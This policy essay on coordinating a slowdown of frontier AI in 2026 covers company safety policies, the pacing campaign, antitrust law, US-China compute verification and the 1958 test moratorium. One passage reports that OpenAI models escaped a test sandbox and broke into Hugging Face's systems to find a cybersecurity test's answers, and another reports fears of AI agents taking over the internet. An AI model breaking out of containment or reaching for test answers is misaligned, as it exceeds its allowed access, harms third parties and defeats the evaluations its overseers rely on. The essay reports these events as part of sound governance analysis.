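Anthropic said it made the February 2026 change because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". The safeguards at issue were also very demanding. One of them, a security standard called RAND Security Level 4, would protect model weights from theft by governments.

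Anthropic's second reason was that its staff had a motive to decide that it had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to stop. Later events give this argument some support. In November 2026, after it had removed the commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the earlier policy, a similar finding would have required it to have much stronger safeguards in place, stop, or use its exception. Nobody can know whether it would have made the announcement under that policy.

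This fits the pattern Kydland and Prescott described. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and the exception suggests that it foresaw the difficulty. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people would be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them not to untie him, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Anthropic could always revise its policy, as Karnofsky noted. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. No outsider could enforce the original promise.

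Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the loss of the commitment but came to see the new policy more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to go on making a promise it wouldn't honour. They also valued its new risk reports, which cover some unreleased models. But a company that stopped work would have sent a much stronger warning than one that published a worrying report and carried on. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

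Anthropic kept some conditional promises. It agreed to delay when it has a clear lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and that delay would last until Anthropic could match them. This resembles the strategy in the repeated game, in which each company holds back for as long as the others do. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the latest version in early December, retains the company's reasoning about collective action.

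OpenAI pledged that if a model reached "critical", the highest risk level in its safety policy, it would pause development until it could build better controls. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the models might have reached the critical level. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July.

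OpenAI has given two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a critical rating for their cyber abilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI has released both models. Releasing them could be consistent with the pledge if its controls were good enough, but the pledge left that judgement to OpenAI.

### The campaign for pacing in 2026

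By the summer of 2026 the leading companies were asking for an arrangement that would cover all of them. On June 4 Anthropic argued in a post called *When AI Builds Itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It said Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and had a credible way to show that they had slowed down. It mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, but did not answer questions about how a pause would work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026).

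OpenAI followed four days later, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including slowing frontier development when necessary. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

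Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A company can therefore stop by itself to fix an immediate problem, but stopping is much harder when rivals may not believe in the danger and the pause is long enough that they could get ahead.

On July 28 employees of the leading companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

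The letter had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. According to an early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than employees overall. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was notably absent.

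Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed the letter because it was deliberately vague about the threat and asked only for preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objected to the vagueness. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If they disagreed like this about the safety of a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look foolish if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz and Soares could both be right, since vague wording makes it easier to gather signatures, but the signatories may disagree when somebody has to decide whether it is time to slow down.

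Amodei went further on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei was worried both by the acceleration in AI research and by the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would admit them on an ongoing basis. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
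- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

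Only the first step included a commitment, and only Anthropic made it. The commitment limited secrecy, but Anthropic could have let evaluators in, answered all their questions and continued at full pace without breaking it.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the idea of slowing down. But they endorsed only the aim. Three days after the essay appeared, Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the rest of the industry had offered little response to its details. The companies had not agreed whether pacing meant limiting the abilities of their models, the computing power they used for research or something else, so nobody could tell whether a company had broken its promise.

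Only a government could force a reluctant company to take part, and Leicht and Singer thought that even one major developer's refusal could leave nearly as much risk as before. But President Trump was against slowing down. Leicht and Singer reported that he had shown no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

On September 29 Trump brought company leaders to the White House to sign an accord he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. The page-long document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Basu summarised the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei called it "a start". David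 Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord lacks most of what would sustain a promise in the repeated game. It states no penalty for signatories, and because it doesn't limit the pace of research, a company that sped up wouldn't be breaking it, so the others would have no violation to retaliate against. Its main value may be that all six companies accepted the principle of outside evaluation, which a later agreement could build on. It also mentions possible future laws or regulations.

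In a roadmap of October 19, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei moved from coordination between companies towards legislation in his second essay, in November.

He also gave a reason for companies to match one another's safety measures without an agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once several recruits have done so. This could well spread inexpensive measures such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to sustain a long pause, since researchers might leave a company that had stopped building new models.

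### The charge of self-interest

When Anthropic called for a slowdown in its June post, it had recently become the most valuable AI company and had filed confidential papers to sell shares only days before. Karpf asks why the public should trust the industry to regulate itself, and why the leading AI company should set the pace for everyone. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it was trying to shape rules to hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation.

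A slowdown could help the leading company. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and every company then works at half its former pace. The rival would need twelve months to reach the point where the leader is today, and the leader could sell a better product throughout. Limiting every company to the same amount of computing power for research would help the leader less, because its rivals could then match its resources.

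Other sceptics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider the June post "a genuine call to slow down". He put the chance of a slowdown at zero and predicted that Musk would never agree to one. Musk responded favourably to the idea in September, but that does not show he would halt a training run. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

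Anthropic's pause in general releases is some evidence that it wasn't only seeking publicity, because withholding a product costs money. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up. But the company can end the pause whenever it likes.

A company's self-interest is also not a reason to reject its proposal, because companies are more likely to keep a promise that serves them. The danger is that the leading company would write terms that serve nobody else. Negotiators could guard against this by letting an independent body set the thresholds and by choosing restraints that burden the leader at least as much as its rivals.

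### Evaluators inside the companies

Promises last longer when rivals can find out quickly that somebody has broken them. In the repeated game, the cheat collected its prize for one month before its rival responded. If the rival takes k months to respond, the cheat collects the prize for k months, and keeping the promise pays only when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For a company with a monthly discount factor of 0.97 and a prize of 50, the right-hand side is about 0.917. If its rivals would detect cheating within two months, the left-hand side is 0.941 and the company keeps its word. If they need three months, the left-hand side falls to 0.913 and the company cheats.

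Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay. Amodei wants them to check whether companies follow their safety commitments, report incidents and assess training as well as the finished model. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In October Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

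OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on agreed subjects and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish what Anthropic doesn't redact. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace also took eleven weeks. A delay that long would be barely short enough to keep the company in the example from breaking its promise, though checking whether a company had started a forbidden training run might be much quicker.

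Rivals also need to learn quickly what the evaluators find. If METR found that one company had broken an agreement but could publish only a redacted summary three months later, the others could not respond in time. An agreement could require evaluators to tell every party within days whether a company was complying, without revealing how its models work. A single organisation with staff at several companies could do this most easily. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its role is close to that of the mutual auditor in *Coordinated Pausing*, but neither company has agreed to pause on its advice.

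### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that want to rely on each other's promises usually sign a contract, but a contract between competitors that restricts what they produce may be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett warned in 2023 that American courts might not accept the public benefit of a pause as a defence.

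A pause and a cartel depend on the same incentives. Cement makers who secretly agree to limit production also have to monitor one another and punish anyone who produces too much. Economists use the formula for repeated cooperation to work out when such a cartel will survive. Antitrust law therefore makes it risky for AI companies to adopt the terms that would make their promises believable.

Alaga and Schuett suggested some ways to reduce the legal risk. Companies could each promise to pause without discussing their plans. An auditor could tell the other companies when one failed a test, so that competitors never spoke directly. Alaga and Schuett also advised companies to avoid sharing commercially sensitive information, setting prices or retaliating against companies that refused to join. But this advice also weakens the commitment, because companies that promise separately can each withdraw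 on their own, and in the repeated game companies keep their promises because they fear retaliation.

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, so similar public statements may not be enough. But a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, and lawyers may advise executives to stop talking to one another about safety.

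Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of work. Companies can improve their own security, publish test results and admit evaluators without consulting competitors, but they can't easily agree on a common date to stop training unless they talk to each other.

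According to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts who answered its question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could issue guidance without waiting for Congress, and companies would then know which discussions the authorities did not plan to challenge. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the one in September, because American customers can bring antitrust cases themselves and claim three times their losses. An exemption passed by Congress could block such cases, but it might also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to limit competition. Neither guidance nor an exemption would change European law.

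Guidance also depends on an administration that wants to give it. Leicht and Singer noted an argument that Trump could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. If he did, a company that wanted to slow down could make only unilateral promises.

A law that required every frontier developer to pause at the threshold would avoid most of these problems. Companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with their competitors, and a regulator could fine any that kept going. The fine would have to grow with the prize. In the earlier example, a company with a discount factor of 0.9 needed a penalty of 8 when the prize was 50, but it would need 58 if the prize rose to 100. An American law would also not restrain developers in China, whose government dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering".

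## Making rival states keep the promise

An American law could stop every developer in the United States, but Chinese companies would use the time to catch up. Unless China stops too, any American pause has to be shorter than the United States' lead.

### How long one country can pause alone

Nobody has a reliable figure for the American lead. The closest thing to a regular measurement compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies run on their own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.

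*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

| Estimate used as the American lead | Lead before the pause | After one month | After one year |
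|---|---|---|---|
| Average open-weight gap in 2026 | 4 months | 3 months ahead | 8 months behind |
| MIRI's estimate for the two countries | 6 months | 5 months ahead | 6 months behind |
| Open-weight gap on secret tests | 8–10 months | 7–9 months ahead | 2–4 months behind |

By every estimate, the United States would still be ahead after MacAskill's one-month convention but would lose its lead during a one-year pause. This assumes that Chinese developers keep working at their usual pace. If they were working four times as fast when the threshold was reached, they would close a four-month lead in one month.

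The gap between closed and open models also differs from the gap between countries, because it depends partly on which models companies choose to give away. Chinese companies keep some of their models closed, so the best Chinese model may be better than the best one that people can download. In that case, the lead over China would be shorter than the gap between closed and open models.

Other evidence suggests a longer lead. American companies have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers may have tuned their models to well-known tests, which would explain why the gap is wider on secret ones. China also has fewer advanced chips, which will matter more as AI systems take over research, because those systems run on chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that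 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The United States could therefore probably keep its lead through the convention and perhaps one extension, provided that nobody stole its best models. A year-long pause would require China's participation. Even if both countries paused, MIRI's researchers expect that another country would catch up with them within a couple of years unless the agreement covered the whole world.

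### Checking that a country has stopped

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. Verification could help a president decide, but only if the promise to pause is specific enough to check.

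*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, examines how governments can turn their goals into checkable claims. Inspectors can check that no data centre on a list is running a training job above a certain size, but they can't check that a country is "developing AI cautiously". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on limits to computing power for a similar reason. A rule that allowed only models with an approved safety case might be better, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to work out how to verify it.

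MIRI's draft treaty turns the idea into detailed rules. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. The United States and China would lead the council that governs the agreement. A technical body would do most of the checking, but each of the two countries could also investigate the other independently.

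Verification would begin with a count of the world's AI chips. New chips are easier to count because only a few factories make the most advanced ones, using machines that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, produces. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its buyer. Chips already sold are harder to find, so the draft would combine mandatory declarations with sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, tips from insiders and surprise inspections.

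Even a small error in counting chips could leave enough unaccounted for to power a large secret project. Suppose that factories have made 10 million chips and countries have declared 9.7 million. Some of the missing 300,000 may have broken. But if all 300,000 work, and each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a good team gets from Nvidia's H100 chip, they could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in under two hours and one a thousand times larger in 11 weeks. They would also draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces, so a country could not easily hide them all in one place.

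The next step is to gather the chips where inspectors can monitor them. According to MIRI's announcement of the draft, each country would move its chips to a smaller number of declared data centres and strictly limit how many could remain at any unmonitored site. If that limit were 16 H100s, an unmonitored site would need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. With 1,000 H100s, it could perform 10²⁴ in 23 days.

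At the declared sites, inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register, seal equipment and install cameras. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that China already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who work under a treaty and alongside Chinese regulators. But those inspections cover civilian nuclear sites, while an AI agreement would have to cover any military data centre large enough to train a forbidden model.

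Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The draft first distinguishes between running existing models and training new ones. In traditional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while answering a customer's question needs only a few chips. Inspectors could therefore learn a lot from the amount of traffic without reading it. The method works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because most of that work is generating answers and so looks much like serving customers.

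MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes closer checks for training runs large enough to need approval. A developer would report its code, data and expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The technical body could then ask for copies of the model at various stages and stop the run if it found something alarming.

Inspectors could also test whether a developer had described its run truthfully by repeating parts of it. Suppose that the developer saves the model at 10,000 points during training. Inspectors choose 30 of the intervals at random and repeat them on their own chips, using the declared code and data. If the developer lied about a fraction f of the intervals, the chance that n checks catch at least one lie is

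1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the intervals in a run's record are falsified, 30 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1% are falsified, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need about 300 checks to raise it to 95%. Even then, they would repeat only 3% of the work. They would have to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. They would also have to account for every hour of chip time, since they couldn't tell from an honest record of one run whether there was a second run on other chips.

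All this access creates a risk of spying, because an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also learn how to train a better model. The MIRI draft would let staff review sensitive data only in person, at the secure site where the developer keeps it. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a claim about a computation without revealing anything else about it. Cryptographers have produced such proofs for small models, but proving a claim about a whole frontier training run would still take far more computing power than the run itself.

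Counting chips reveals little about research. A team that found a way to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the usual computing power might do much of its work on a whiteboard. The draft therefore bans research that brings superintelligence closer or would make the agreement impossible to verify, and relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends legal protection for employees who can confirm or contradict their companies' claims.

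If each person on a secret project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 staff would have a 92% chance of being exposed within the year, and one with 50 staff would have a 22% chance. Real projects can stay secret for much longer, because governments choose loyal people and punish those who talk. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in an illegal biological weapons programme that began in the early 1970s, and Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

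| Task | Methods that exist | Methods still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Factory, sales and customs records | Location checks that a chip's owner can't fake |
| Find hidden data centres | Satellites, electricity records and spies | Reliable detection of small sites in ordinary buildings |
| Watch declared sites | Inspectors, seals and cameras | Enclosures that a government can't open unnoticed |
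| Check computations | Reviews of code and logs, and repeats of small samples | Routine checks on the largest runs, and proofs that reveal no secrets |
| Detect forbidden research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Few promising technical methods |

Shih and colleagues group the verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ones, and find that some are more mature than others. They want the two countries to develop the tools in a way both can trust, since neither would rely on equipment that only the other had designed.

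AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for advanced verification methods, because inspectors who worked alongside a company's staff, examined its equipment and questioned its employees could make a large secret training run extremely difficult. This is a good argument about declared sites, and such inspections would be enough for a one-month pause, when a hidden project would have little time to achieve anything. Over several years, undeclared chips and better algorithms would become more dangerous, and inspectors at declared sites would be least likely to find them.

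### Detecting a breakout in time

An inspection system has to catch a serious violation early enough for the other parties to respond, though no system will catch every violation on the first day. The time available depends on the violator's breakout time, which is how long it would need to build the prohibited capability once it started cheating.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up almost all its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. This lengthened the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The other countries judged that a year would be enough to notice such an attempt and respond.

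An AI agreement would hold only if

d + r < w/s

Here d is the number of months the other parties need to detect the violation, and r is the number they need to respond effectively. Getting from permitted models to the forbidden capability would take w months at the old pace of research, and the violator can work s times as fast. The right-hand side is the breakout time.

Suppose that the forbidden capability is 12 months of work away. Inspectors need four months to detect a violation, and the other governments need six to agree on sanctions and make them hurt. The total is ten months, so the agreement holds with two to spare. Changes to the terms or the technology give different results:

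| Situation | Detection and response | Breakout time | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 + 6 = 10 months | 12 months | Yes |
| AI makes research 1.5 times as fast | 4 + 6 = 10 months | 8 months | No |
| The same, with continuous monitoring | 1 + 6 = 7 months | 8 months | Yes |
| The same as the second row, but with an earlier stopping point | 4 + 6 = 10 months | 18/1.5 = 12 months | Yes |
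| A secret project with few chips, working at half the old pace | 15 + 6 = 21 months | 24 months | Yes |

A small hidden project need not ruin an agreement. It is harder to find than a large one, but it also makes slower progress. A project that is both small and fast would be dangerous, and better algorithms could make one possible.

AI is harder to control in this way than uranium because a better model speeds up work on its successor, whereas enriching half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enriching the rest. Suppose that, at the current pace of research, a dangerous system is 24 months beyond one model and 12 months beyond a newer one. If the newer model doubles that pace, an agreement that permits it leaves a breakout time of six months, compared with 24 if only the older model is allowed. Negotiators who want a long breakout time therefore have to set the limit well below the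 dangerous level, or make companies withdraw models they already have.

Governments also need a larger margin because the pace of AI research is harder to predict than the output of a centrifuge. If forecasts could be wrong by a factor of three, governments that need a year would have to aim for three.

The other parties could try to stop a violation by imposing sanctions, cutting off chip supplies or, in an extreme case, sabotaging or attacking the violator's data centres. MIRI's draft allows its members to disrupt dangerous projects if weaker measures fail. The other parties could instead resume their own research, much as companies in the repeated game stop cooperating when a rival cheats. Resuming research is quicker, but it leaves the violator with a head start. A country that worked for four months at 1.5 times the old pace before anyone noticed would make six months of progress, enough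 to catch up if it had started six months behind.

### What China objects to

Chinese officials have rejected the American calls for a slowdown, but not cooperation on safety. On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". President Trump dismissed controls the same day, writing that the only control the United States needed was a strong and smart president (Forlini, 2026, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

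*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI wanted to contain China's AI industry and preserve American technological dominance, because they feared that China was closing the gap. The experts warned that this thinking could split the world's AI supply chain, and called for open and inclusive governance instead.

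*美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls the proposed slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser plotted to kill the guest. On this account, the United States is willing to slow down a little for safety but not to let China narrow the gap. If a joint slowdown relied on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, existing American standards could become the international rules and limit China's room to catch up. If China refused to join, Americans would accuse it of shirking its responsibility for global safety.

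These suspicions have some basis. Bessent and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, both said that week that the United States needs to stay ahead of China, and Amodei himself wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. A pause that kept every developer at its current level would also preserve the American lead, whatever its proponents intended.

An agreement could meet part of the objection by setting one ceiling for every country instead of freezing each at its present level. If China were six months behind the United States, it could keep working until it reached the ceiling, and both countries would then wait there. They could also write the tests jointly and require inspectors from both countries to approve large training runs, as in the MIRI draft. But the United States would lose the lead that protects it if China cheats, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge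 this drawback of their plan.

### Inducements and penalties

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States must be prepared to threaten to hold China back ("throttling") to encourage a mutual deal. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, they argued that a country in second place could face annihilation in a war if its rival gained overwhelming military power through AI.

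Threats and better terms can partly replace each other. Suppose China's leaders value racing at 30 and a deal that leaves them permanently second at 10. They would prefer the deal only if a threatened penalty lowered the value of racing by more than 20. If the terms let China draw level, and its leaders valued that at 25, a penalty of just over 5 would be enough. Some penalties, such as cutting trade, would also hurt the United States, so a threat to impose a smaller one is easier to believe.

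China can retaliate against American threats by cutting off rare earths, metals that many electronic devices need. It dominates the supply, and the two governments were still discussing American worries about shortages in September, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A cutoff might harm both economies more than it slows the AI race.

The United States has also imposed some of its strongest restrictions without asking for a pause in return. On November 16 it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The restrictions may lengthen the American lead, but they give China no reason to slow down unless Washington offers to relax them in exchange. They may also become less effective over time. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy is the H200, and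 Bessent said that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own.

Rewards could help too. MIRI's researchers suggest offering countries greater security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. MacAskill's convention would offer a seat at the talks to any country that verifiably paused. That seat may not be worth much to China, though, if the United States keeps the final say.

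Some American analysts doubt that any offer would work. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges that China's government has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but is not very willing to make or keep firm commitments. That is a reason to make an agreement depend on inspections. It would justify avoiding an agreement altogether only if China refused inspections or if they could not detect a violation in time.

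### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The leaders of the two countries met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They have not agreed to limit the development of AI.

The September summit produced the most on AI. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Another exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The White House said both leaders would now use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still used "artificial intelligence".

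In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

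EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This agreement resembles the rules for automated soldiers that governments should settle early, but Bessent described no way to check that either country was following it.

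The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Trade will compete with AI for their attention, because their tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two American views of what the dialogue should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo expects something closer to crisis management, in which the governments agree on red lines. Crisis management is easier to negotiate and could still support an agreement to slow or pause AI. Governments could use the incident channel to tell each other that a threshold was near, or to explain suspicious activity at a data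 centre before the other side assumed the worst.

Anything more ambitious may come too late. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that talks will take at least one to two years and lead to overlapping arrangements instead of a single treaty. One obstacle is that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. If the talks that began in September 2026 took one to two years, they would end between September 2027 and September 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that can replace a company's researchers will probably exist by the end of 2027.

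### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped testing nuclear weapons before agreeing on a treaty or a way to verify one. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had grown since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and invited the others to follow.

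In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect most nuclear explosions down to five kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when treaty talks were due to begin. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to test before the deadline. The United States carried out 37 tests in seven weeks, and the Soviet Union resumed testing and continued until November 3, three days after the talks had opened. Announcing an AI pause's start date in advance could likewise set off a rush of large training runs.

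The pause gave diplomats time, but new evidence complicated their task. American scientists found that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. They also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The United States therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet soil. At one point it asked for 20 a year, while the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered three.

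The commitment meanwhile weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the West did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and relations between the superpowers worsened.

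At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. It had prepared in secret, and it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. One was the largest man-made explosion ever, over 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States detected the tests immediately and resumed its own underground tests within two weeks. But it needed until April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere, a delay that verification alone would not have prevented.

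The moratorium had lasted almost three years without inspections, much longer than the one-month pause MacAskill proposes. But breaking an AI pause poses a different danger, because a country that secretly trained AI for three years might no longer have any rivals able to deter it. When a country resumed weapons testing, it gained some knowledge about its weapons, but its rivals still had enough bombs to deter it.

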